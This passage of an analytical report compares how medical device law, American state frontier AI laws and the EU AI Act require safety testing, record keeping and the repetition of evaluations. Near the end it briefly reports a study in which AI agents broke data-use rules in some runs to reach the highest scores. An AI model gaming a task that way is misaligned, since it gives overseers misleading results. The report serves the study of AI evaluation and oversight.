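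The distinction suits aviation, where a regulator certifies a design and every aircraft of that type has to match it. If 200 airliners each learned from their own flights, there would soon be 200 different designs. A manufacturer can still improve a learned system by retraining it on the ground, testing the new version and installing it across the fleet as a change to the design.

Learning in flight also undermines the statistical evidence, because every change resets the count of failure-free hours and a system that changes constantly never accumulates any. Evidence for such a system would have to cover the learning process, including how far and how fast it may alter the controls and what takes over if it goes wrong. A controller that adapts within seconds to a damaged wing might save an aircraft that a fixed one would lose, but it would be adapting in conditions that nobody had tested.

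Annex 22 and the aviation documents agree about learning, but Annex 22 adds a second condition, deterministic output. This does less than freezing the model to keep old evidence relevant. A frozen model that samples its words will still have the same output probabilities next year for any given input, so last year's failure rates still apply if people ask the same sorts of questions.

### Changes as a source of defects

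Makers can still change a frozen model between releases, and they have good reasons to fix bugs and add features. FDA's 2002 guidance reports an analysis of 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998, which attributed 242 (7.7 percent) to software failures. In 192 of those 242 (79 percent), someone had introduced the defect by changing the software after its first production and distribution.

The figures show that testing software only before first sale would have missed the origin of about four in five software recalls. They don't establish that a change is riskier than a first release, because a product has one first release and may have dozens of changes, and the figures leave out how many changes went well. They also count recalls regardless of severity, which can range from a nuisance to a death.

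FDA explains that a small local change can have a large effect elsewhere in a program, so after any change the maker has to re-establish that the software is validated. The maker should analyse how far the effects of the change could reach, then rerun tests on unchanged parts that could be affected, a step called regression testing.

Suppose a programmer makes the infusion pump's screen smoother by storing the calculated dose and refreshing it once a second. The change isn't meant to affect safety, but the routine that enforces the dose limit reads the same stored figure. A nurse who changes 2.5 millilitres an hour to 25 and presses start before the next refresh would therefore get past the limit. A test of the screen would not catch this. The programmer should be able to see from the traceability links between the stored figure, the limit routine and its tests that the fast-typing test needs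 to be rerun, and it would fail.

Retrained models are harder to handle, because retraining can alter every parameter slightly and nobody can trace which behaviour depends on which parameters. The tester has little choice but to repeat every test, and has to check which errors changed as well as the total score. Suppose the old version of a model gets 50 of 1,000 test images wrong and the new version gets 40 wrong. The new version may have corrected 35 old errors and introduced 25 new ones. If 20 of the new errors are cracked tablets that the model failed to catch, the factory is worse off despite the better score, because those are the most serious errors.

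### When a change needs a new submission

American device makers need FDA's agreement for some changes and only have to document others. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out the rules. A device that reached the market through a 510(k) notification needs a new notification if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or if it is a major change in the intended use. With some exceptions, a device with premarket approval needs a supplement to that approval for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, even if the effect is not significant.

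For other changes, the maker records the change under its quality system, and the holder of a premarket approval also includes it in periodic reports. The maker would record a new colour for the pump's start-up screen in this way. A new method of calculating the dose limit would very likely need a submission, as would selling the hospital pump to families for home use.

The maker is the first to judge which kind of change it has, so its file should explain the reasoning in case an inspector later disagrees. When software improves through frequent retraining, the rules give a company a reason to leave hospitals with a worse version if every better one requires a new submission and months of waiting.

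### Predetermined change control plans

FDA proposed a way around this in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. A maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its original submission. If FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can later make the planned changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan. FDA issued detailed guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

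A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the planned changes and the performance the maker expects from each. FDA asks for this description to be detailed and specific, so "We will improve the algorithm" would not be enough. The modification protocol describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how the maker will reduce the risks.

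A hypothetical program looks for bleeding in CT scans of adults' heads and moves suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's list. FDA has cleared it for scanners from two manufacturers. Its plan describes two changes. The company may retrain the same type of model on more scans so that it catches more bleeds, and may extend the program to a third manufacturer's scanners.

The protocol calls for 400 new scans with bleeding and 600 without, from hospitals that supplied no training data, with three radiologists agreeing on the correct answer for each. After retraining, the company must be able to claim with 95 percent confidence that the program catches at least 90 percent of bleeds and leaves at least 88 percent of scans without bleeding unflagged. For the third manufacturer's scanners, it must support the same 90 percent figure on a separate set of 100 scans with bleeding. The impact assessment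 lists the risk that the new version will find more large bleeds but fewer small ones, so the protocol requires a separate result for small bleeds. The assessment also lists the risk that false alarms could lead radiologists to ignore the list of flagged scans, and it commits the company to keeping the previous version ready to restore.

The retrained program catches 376 of the 400 bleeds, or 94 percent. Allowing for chance, the company can claim about 92 percent. The program correctly clears 546 of the 600 scans without bleeding, which supports a claim of about 89 percent. Its results for small bleeds are no worse than before. On the new scanners it catches 91 of 100 bleeds, but a sample of that size supports a claim of only about 85 percent, which is below the required 90.

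| Proposed change | Position under the plan | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on more scans | Covered, and meets the criteria | Release it and keep the records |
| Third manufacturer's scanners | Covered, but fails its criterion | Not release it on these results |
| Faster loading, with no effect on safety | Needs no plan | Document it under the quality system |
| Scans of children | Not covered | Make a new submission |
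| Telling doctors that a patient has no bleeding | Not covered, and a new intended use | Make a new submission |

The company cannot now lower the criterion for the new scanners, because the criterion is part of what FDA authorised. It can improve the model and try again if the protocol provides for a second attempt, preferably on fresh scans. Using a bigger sample without improving the model would be expensive, because if the true rate is 91 percent, the company would need more than 2,000 scans with bleeding to show that the rate exceeds 90 percent. Healthcare Dive reports that changes under a plan must stay within the device's intended use, so even a better plan could not have covered the changes in the last two rows.

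One worry about these plans is that FDA agrees to a version of the software that does not exist yet. The company runs the tests, evaluates the results and decides whether the software has passed, and the agency might see the results only at an inspection. But the company must commit to the passing criteria before it sees the results, which is more than many software developers do. The law also lets FDA require a company to notify it when a device does not function as intended under the plan. When a company seeks to market a device by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one, the law requires a comparison with the version FDA reviewed, so a competitor could not compare its product with an updated version of the bleeding detector.

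It is unclear how common the plans are. Healthcare Dive reports that FDA has authorised them through all three routes to market: the 510(k), premarket approval, and the De Novo route for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device. FDA reports "strong interest" since 2019 and says that most of the plans it has reviewed were for devices that use machine learning. Neither source gives a count. The plans are therefore in use, but a typical cleared AI device may not have one.

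FDA's guidance also covers devices that update themselves, which the draft Annex 22 rules out for critical uses. In principle, the bleeding detector could retrain every night and install the new version without anyone's approval. The protocol would also have to run automatically, with software that collects new scans, tests the new version and discards it if it fails. The hard part is probably getting correct answers for the new scans, because three radiologists will not label a fresh set every night. If the program instead relied on the diagnoses the hospital's doctors made that day, it could learn their mistakes, as the tablet inspector learned to accept chipped tablets.

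## Documented testing duties proposed and enacted for frontier AI

A device maker that updates its software under a predetermined plan must keep the test results behind each update, and an FDA inspector can ask for them. Legislators in California and New York tried to impose a similar duty on frontier model developers, using nearly the same clause in both states. California's governor vetoed the bill, and New York replaced its version about three months after the governor signed it. The clause is the closest American frontier AI law has come to requiring something like a medical device's design file.

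### The test-record clause

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and some models made from them by further training. The bill required developers to assess whether such a model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" before releasing it or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill also required developers to record the tests and results used in the assessment in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and to keep this record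 for as long as the model was available, plus five years.

Because the bill named harms instead of uses, a developer could comply without deciding what its model was for. Its definition of harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so asking a model to describe a pathogen would reveal little about whether it could cause a harm the bill covered. A tester would have to compare what people achieve with the model against what they achieve with public sources alone.

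The bill did not specify a test or a pass mark, but it prohibited the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. A developer's records would have mattered most after something had gone wrong, because if the state sued, the rigour of the developer's evaluation and documentation would have helped to show whether it had taken reasonable care.

The retention period was better designed than many in device law because it could not end while the model was still on offer. How the rule would have worked for a model that anyone can download is less clear. Thousands of copies would remain on other people's computers after the developer stopped distributing it, so a cautious developer might have concluded that the five years would never begin.

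The clause mentioned third parties only to define how detailed the record had to be, and it gave no one a right to see the record. The state's Attorney General could request unredacted copies of the developer's safety protocol and annual audit report, and the auditor could see whatever unredacted material the audit required. The bill did not give the Attorney General a similar right to the test record, so the state would presumably have needed a subpoena or a lawsuit to get it.

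Penalties for poor records would also have been weak. The largest was up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation, and it would have applied only if the violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer had only failed to keep test records, the state could probably have obtained no more than a court order. Under device law, by contrast, missing quality records are a violation in themselves.

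Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, in a dispute partly about whether to regulate models by their size or by their use. New York then took up the bill's clause on recording tests in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. An early print on the New York State Senate's website, S6953-A, applied the clause to "any assessment of the frontier model", while California's had covered only the assessment of critical harms. The final print, S6953-B, kept the duty to record tests in enough detail to replicate them and to retain the record for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. New York's governor signed it in December 2025.

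### What New York put in its place

The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a page in a tracker of technology laws. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the original text and replaced it with one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The tracker's entry for the original law, Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, lists 19 March 2026 as the date it came into force. If that is right, the test-record duty applied to developers in New York for eight days.

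The new text has no clause on test records, and its only retention duty concerns redactions. When publishing a document required by the act, a developer may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must then describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and "retain the unredacted information for five years".

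This covers much less than the original clause did. Suppose a developer asks its model 600 questions about making a pathogen more dangerous, and specialists grade the answers. The developer publishes a half-page summary, with two sentences redacted because they identify the pathogen and the step where the model was most helpful. Under the original act, the developer would have had to keep a record detailed enough for someone else to repeat the procedure, which would surely have included the questions, the grading instructions and the model's settings. Under the amendment, it must keep only the two redacted sentences. It may delete the rest of its test records the next day, because it never put them in a published document. A developer could also reduce what it has to keep by writing a vaguer summary that needs fewer redactions.

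The amendment doesn't say when the five years begin. The natural reading is that they begin on the date of publication. If so, the unredacted text about a model that stays on sale for six years could be deleted a year before sales end.

Developers still have some reason to keep their evidence. The act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. A company accused of lying about the 600 questions would want to produce them. But the law lets companies choose whether to keep such evidence, and one with embarrassing results might prefer not to.

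New York could still require more by regulation. The amendment creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and lets it consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would aid safety and transparency. That power would seem to cover a rule on what developers must report about their tests, but it is more doubtful that it covers a rule on what records they must keep privately.

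### What the three state laws require

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In 2025 California enacted SB 53, a new bill by the same senator, which has applied since January 2026. New York's amended act closely follows SB 53, and in July 2026 Illinois enacted a third law along the same lines, SB 315.

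The California, Illinois and New York laws all put the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 requires the framework to cover ten subjects, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which reproduces the law's main section. These include the thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the measures it applies when a model reaches one, and its use of outside evaluators. In California and Illinois, the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" these subjects. New York's law is slightly more demanding, since the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*.

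A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. A large developer must use the report to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Illinois calls for these summaries to be in a machine-readable format.

Each of the three laws requires the developer to write its own framework and comply with it. None requires a specific test, sets a pass mark, states how many times a developer must run a test, or requires it to keep the underlying results. A developer that commits in its framework to a trial with novice biologists before every release breaks the law if it skips one, but almost any evaluation would satisfy a commitment only to "evaluate biological risk". The penalties for large developers in New York and Illinois reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.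 For a company at the revenue threshold, the penalty for a first violation is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

Device makers also write their own test plans and acceptance criteria, but their plans have to satisfy an outside standard, ISO 13485, and an assessor often reviews the results before sale. The state laws don't require anyone outside the company to agree that its framework is good enough. They also give companies some reason to promise little, because a company that promises more exposes itself to more penalties. Since the frameworks are published, public criticism and comparison with competitors encourage companies to promise more.

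The transparency report must state the model's "intended uses". Device validation depends on the same phrase, but the state laws attach no testing duty to it. A developer could presumably comply by writing "general assistance". The phrase may still matter in a dispute over whether a chatbot is a medical device, since it would put the company's own description of the chatbot's purpose on record.

The rules for changes to a model are similarly light. A developer must publish a new report before or when it releases a "substantially modified" version, but it explains in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. An American device maker also makes the first judgment about a change, but it must apply FDA's test.

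A developer does not have to issue a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. Large developers must instead send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. SB 1047 would have required developers to have a test record before using a model, even internally, for anything other than training and evaluation.

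The laws also require reports of "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that injures someone. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Creating New Requirements for Developers* puts California's deadline at 15 days after discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York and Illinois, the report needs little more than a date, a reason the event qualifies and a short description. An investigator checking whether the developer's tests had missed the problem would have to rely on the records the developer had chosen to keep.

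### Audits in Illinois and a proposal in New York

Illinois is the first state to require an outside check, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists registration of large developers and whistleblower protection among the law's duties that start on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audits among those that start a year later.

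The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on its findings. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks and transparency, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

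The audit covers compliance, so the auditor does not have to decide whether the model is safe or whether the framework requires the right tests. It can still be useful, because the auditor is allowed to see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. If the developer reported that its model failed to help with a pathogen, the auditor could ask for the 600 graded answers and check the claim against them. FDA investigators uncovered the problems at Industrial Bio-Test by the same kind of comparison.

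The check works only if the test data still exist at the time of the audit. The act requires the developer to show the auditor what is necessary, but contains no general duty to preserve test data until then. A developer could therefore delete its test transcripts before the audit and leave the auditor with only a summary and nothing to check it against. A careful auditor would report this as a weakness in internal controls, and the developer's own framework might forbid it. The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and ban copying or note-taking, which protects dangerous information but makes the audit harder for others to review.

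The developer must keep the unredacted audit report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". Morrison Foerster reads this as referring to the model in question. The word "a" also allows a reading in which the five years start only when the company has no frontier model in use. Under that reading, a company that replaces its models every few months could have to keep every audit report indefinitely.

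The public receives a redacted copy of the report. The state may request access to the report, but the act says that this access is also "with redactions". A separate provision exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislators evidently thought the state might obtain one, though they gave it no right to do so.

The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced on 15 May, would go further by requiring large developers to hire a third-party verifier each year and keep the verifier's report for at least five years. The state's new office and the Attorney General could inspect the unredacted report. The verifier would also have to judge whether the developer's redactions were justified, where its framework was too vague to assess, and whether its public statements contradicted the findings. From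 2029, only state-accredited verifiers could do the work.

The bill went to a Senate committee when it was introduced. A verifier with the power to call a framework vague would put some pressure on a developer that promises only to "evaluate biological risk", though the bill would not restore the test-record clause. Accreditation would also address a problem in the Illinois scheme, where the audited company chooses its own auditor and decides whether that auditor is competent.

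### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and for general-purpose models. The high-risk rules resemble device law. A system is high-risk if its purpose is on a list that includes recruitment and credit scoring. It is also high-risk if it is, or is part of, a product that already needs outside assessment under certain EU safety laws. Many medical devices that use AI fall into the second group.

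The main duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand. Under Article 11, it must prepare technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. An annex requires this documentation to include the testing procedures, the data, the measures of accuracy, and test logs and reports dated and signed by the responsible people. This duty to keep test records resembles those on device makers, and it is workable because the provider has stated what the system is for.

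Article 18 of the AI Act requires providers to keep documentation for ten years after they place a system on the market or put it into service. European device law counts ten years from the sale of the last device. The AI Act defines placing on the market as the first time a provider supplies a system in the EU, so if software stays in use for twelve years, its provider might lawfully discard the documentation two years before that use ends. A substantially changed version would presumably have its own ten-year period.

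Article 12 requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically while they operate, so that people can trace their functioning and identify risks. The American device quality rules have no such requirement. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is enough for an overdose that burns the patient the same day, but the provider of a program that reads scans should keep logs longer, because a patient may not find out about a missed tumour for two years.

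A provider that changes a high-risk system after sale needs a new conformity assessment if the change is a "substantial modification". A change qualifies if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the act, or if it alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and its original file describes a yearly retraining with set limits on accuracy. Retraining within those limits is not a substantial modification. Using the software to choose which employees to dismiss is a new purpose, so the company would need a new assessment. The rule for planned changes works much like the FDA's predetermined change control plans.

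The EU postponed these duties in 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, largely because the technical standards that companies need were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

AI-enabled medical devices are in the later group if a notified body must assess them. Their makers may combine the AI Act's documentation with the file they already keep under device law, and the assessment covers both. The Commission's proposed revision of the device regulations would also move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act. Most of the high-risk duties, including those on logs and testing, would then apply to them only if the EU wrote those duties into device law. Manufacturers favour this change because it would spare them overlapping rules.

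### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The second set of rules applies to developers of general-purpose models, whatever customers build with them. Article 53 requires technical documentation that covers a model's training, testing and evaluation results. Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, falls into this category. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The EU therefore requires a type of test, which none of the American state laws does, but developers choose the particular tests.

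Developers can follow the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not follow it must show compliance another way. The Code's safety and security chapter describes what evidence of compliance should look like.

Under Measure 7.3, the developer's report to the EU's AI Office documents how the developer identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks. The report includes the results of its evaluations and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant one. With the pathogen test, the office could read five of the 600 answers and judge whether the graders had been too generous. Random choice prevents the developer from selecting the most reassuring answers. Five examples are few, though the office can ask for more. If the model had given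 dangerous help in 5 percent of its answers, there would be about a 77 percent chance that none of the five showed it.

Measure 7.6 requires a developer to revise the report when it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance because users have found a way around the safeguards. For its most capable models, the developer must generally provide an updated report at least every six months. Device law has no close equivalent to this schedule for a product that has not changed. The schedule makes sense for a general-purpose model because people can find new uses for it even when its parameters stay the same.

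Measure 10.1 sets the longest retention period. For at least ten years after placing the model on the market, the developer must keep a detailed description of the model's design, its evaluations and their results, and its safety measures. The AI Office may ask to see this documentation. Measure 9.4 requires the developer to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the record or of the incident, whichever is later.

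Measure 10.1 is the closest rule now in use to the clause that California and New York dropped. It doesn't mention replication by third parties, so a developer could describe an evaluation in detail without preserving everything needed to repeat it. The retention period also differs. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the test record until five years after a model was withdrawn, while the Code requires them to keep the evaluation record until ten years after release. For a model released everywhere on 1 March 2027 and withdrawn on 1 March 2029, SB 1047's period would have ended on 1 March 2034, and the Code's would end on 1 March 2037. The Code's period is longer for any model on sale for less than five years, which so far has covered most of them. For a model on sale for eight years, SB 1047's period would have been three years longer.

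Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the signatories on the Commission's first list in August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Refusing to sign does not exempt a company from Articles 53 and 55, which have applied to new models since August 2025.

The Commission gained the power to enforce those articles on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million, a hundred times the largest penalty for a repeated violation in New York or Illinois.

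### Federal drafts and the future of the state laws

Congress has passed no equivalent law, and the proposals before it would both add duties and limit what states may require. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) that would have let federal law override state laws for three years. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, the draft would also have had a federal AI centre license "independent verification organizations" to audit developers and judge whether the developers' frameworks reduced risk enough.

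On 23 July, the two members introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require a large frontier developer to publish a framework and have an outsider audit its compliance every year. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and decide which changes to a model count as substantial. The state laws largely leave both decisions to the developer.

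Very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also face an assessment by a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the developer's practices made the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is much closer to FDA's judgment about a high-risk device than anything in state law is. The bill names no test, but to get a licence, a verifier would have to submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposed to use, and the department would have to find them adequate.

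The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to follow its recommendations. Verifiers would therefore have reason to be strict and to keep thorough records of their own. But the standard is very difficult to apply, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that a given model will contribute to a disaster, and the expected benefits of a general-purpose model are almost as uncertain.

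As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill would clearly block New York's S10373. It would probably also block a revived test-record clause, although a state could argue that keeping a private record is not transparency.

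Trahan has since changed course. On 19 November she released an outline of a version with "floor preemption", under which federal law would displace only weaker state laws, and states could keep or add stricter duties. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that she may advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Someone would still have to decide which duties are stricter, which may not be obvious when one law requires better audits and another requires longer record retention.

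The full text of the new version was still unpublished at the end of November. Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the next Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers. Earlier attempts to override state AI laws have made little progress in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that some state laws conflict with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these executive measures is a statute, and EPIC, a privacy group, disputes that the president or the commission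 can preempt state law.

For now, a large American developer has to plan for three state laws and, if it sells in Europe, the AI Act. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the state laws already amount to a national standard in practice, because developers release the same models across the country.

### The record duties compared

The table covers only duties to keep records or reports. "No one named" means the provision gives no outsider a right of access, though a court could still order the company to produce the record.

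| Duty | Trigger | Retention period | Who may see the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047: replicable test record (vetoed) | Release, or use beyond training and evaluation | While the model is available, plus 5 years | The auditor, as necessary |
| New York RAISE Act as first signed: replicable test record (replaced) | Deployment | Deployment plus 5 years | No one named |
| California SB 53 and amended RAISE Act: unredacted text of published documents | Redaction of a required document | 5 years, with no starting event named | No one named |
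| Illinois SB 315: unredacted text of published documents | Redaction of a required document | 5 years, with no starting event named | The auditor, from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315: audit report | Annual audit, from 2028 | Deployment plus 5 years | The state and the public, with redactions |
| New York S10373: verifier's report (proposed) | Annual verification | At least 5 years | The state, without redactions; the public gets a summary |
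| EU AI Act: technical documentation of high-risk systems | Placing on the market or putting into service | 10 years | National authorities, and a notified body where one is involved |
| EU AI Act: automatic logs of high-risk systems | Operation of the system | Usually at least 6 months | National authorities, on request |
| EU Code of Practice: evaluation records | Placing the model on the market | At least 10 years | The AI Office, on request |
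| EU Code of Practice: incident records | A serious incident | At least 5 years from the record or the incident, whichever is later | The AI Office, on request |

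## What it takes to repeat a safety test on a general-purpose model

The test-record clause that California and New York dropped required enough detail to replicate the testing procedure, but it did not require that a repeat test give the same result. A language model that samples its words can give different answers to the same question, so an outsider could follow a developer's procedure exactly and still get a different score. A law that calls for "replicable" tests could therefore mean any of three things.

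### Reconstruction, repetition and reproduction

Suppose an outsider receives the full record of the 600-question pathogen test. To reconstruct the test, they read the graded answers, check them against the grading instructions and add up the score. The model does not have to run again, or even still exist. To repeat the test, they put the same questions to the same model with the same settings and grade the answers the same way. To reproduce the result, they must also get about the same score.

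The American laboratory rules in Part 58 require only that a study can be reconstructed, while SB 1047's clause would have required a record that allowed a test to be repeated. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* calls for reproduction, at least on paper. Its glossary defines reproducibility as the ability to obtain "consistent model evaluation results" with the same data, code and conditions, but does not specify how close two results must be to count as consistent. It also lets a developer show reproducibility in easier ways, such as passing peer review or giving the AI Office adequate data, code and documentation, so a developer could probably satisfy the definition without anyone running the test twice.

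A test can meet one of these standards and fail another. Anyone can rerun a public benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and match a developer's score, even if the developer has deleted its own model's answers. A faulty grading program will produce the same wrong score every time, so rerunning the test would not reveal the fault, though reading the graded answers might.

### What the record would contain

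A list of questions is fairly easy to write down. A harder case is an invented test in which a developer gives its model a command line and asks it to break into a copy of a company's computer network. The model tries 100 times, always from the same starting point, and succeeds 12 times. To repeat this test, an outsider would need a record along these lines:

| Part of the record | Example entry |
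|---|---|
| Model version | Build of 3 March, with a digital fingerprint of the parameter file; safety filters off |
| System prompt | Full text of the standing instructions given to the model |
| Tools | Command line, no internet access; saved copies of the network and of the program that connects the model to it |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0; at most 200,000 word fragments per attempt |
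| Number of attempts | 100, all counted |
| Scoring | Success means reading a file on the finance server within four hours; a script checks this, and two engineers review every success |
| Elicitation effort | Two engineers for three weeks; 14 prompts tried on a practice network |
| Human baseline | Eight professional security testers, four hours each; five succeeded |
| Transcripts | All 100 kept, with five chosen at random for the published report |

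According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), nobody can meaningfully replicate a study that omits the model version, system prompt and temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely word. The paper also warns that a system may change after the test. A product name is therefore not enough to identify a model. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) specified exact model names when they tested models over the internet, but could not record which build the host was running.

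Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by improving its prompts or tools. Without a record of this work, a reader cannot tell whether a poor result reflects a weak model or too little effort at elicitation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, asks evaluators who refine a test between runs to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results (*Best Practice*, 2026).

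The number of attempts affects what a score means. If 12 percent of single attempts succeed, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can try ten times will succeed at least once about 72 percent of the time. A report that gives only the 12 percent figure could make the model look much safer than it is.

Scoring rules can also hide a difference between models. OpenAI's 2025 report on its o3 model lists the same score, 59 percent, for o3 and its predecessor o1 on a virology test with one correct choice per question. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that the test's makers later ran the harder form they recommend, in which the model must pick every correct choice. On that form, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent.

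Transcripts help because a reviewer cannot tell from a score how the model got it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had AI agents improve a program that predicts late flights. In 10 of 312 runs, the agent broke the rules on which data it could use, and those runs included the seven highest scores. The researchers found the violations by tracing the data through every program the agents delivered. In the network test, a reviewer might similarly find that in several "successes" the model used a password the testers had left in a file by mistake.

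### Twelve successes, then eighteen

The developer's 12 successes in 100 attempts give an estimated success rate of 12 percent, but the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. The Wilson formula, a standard method for calculating a confidence interval for a proportion *p* from *n* attempts, is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 95 percent confidence, *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.12 and *n* = 100, the interval is (0.139 ± 0.067) ÷ 1.038, or about 7 to 20 percent. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post from the same international network, the AAIMES Network, recommends such intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a score of 83 out of 100 has an interval of 74 to 89 percent.

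If an outsider repeats the test exactly and the model succeeds 18 times, the interval is about 12 to 27 percent, which overlaps heavily with the first. The estimated difference is 6 points, with an interval from −4 to +16. If the true rate were 15 percent both times, two tests of this size would differ by six or more successes over a quarter of the time. The second result therefore gives little reason to suspect that the developer misreported its test or changed the model. It is also weak evidence that the two rates are equal, since the data are compatible with a second rate 16 points higher.

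The difference could still matter. If the developer's safety framework calls for extra safeguards at a success rate of 15 percent, the model passes the first test and fails the second. The combined result is 30 successes in 200 attempts, with an interval of about 11 to 21 percent, so the true rate could be on either side of the threshold. Each test would need about 550 attempts to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a true rate of 12 percent from one of 18 percent. Running that many attempts takes few resources for a multiple-choice quiz but many for a four-hour break-in.

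A repeat with 30 successes would be harder to explain by chance. If nothing had changed, a gap that large would occur only about twice in a thousand pairs of tests. The outsider and the developer would then have to compare their records line by line, and might find that one of them had allowed the model more time.

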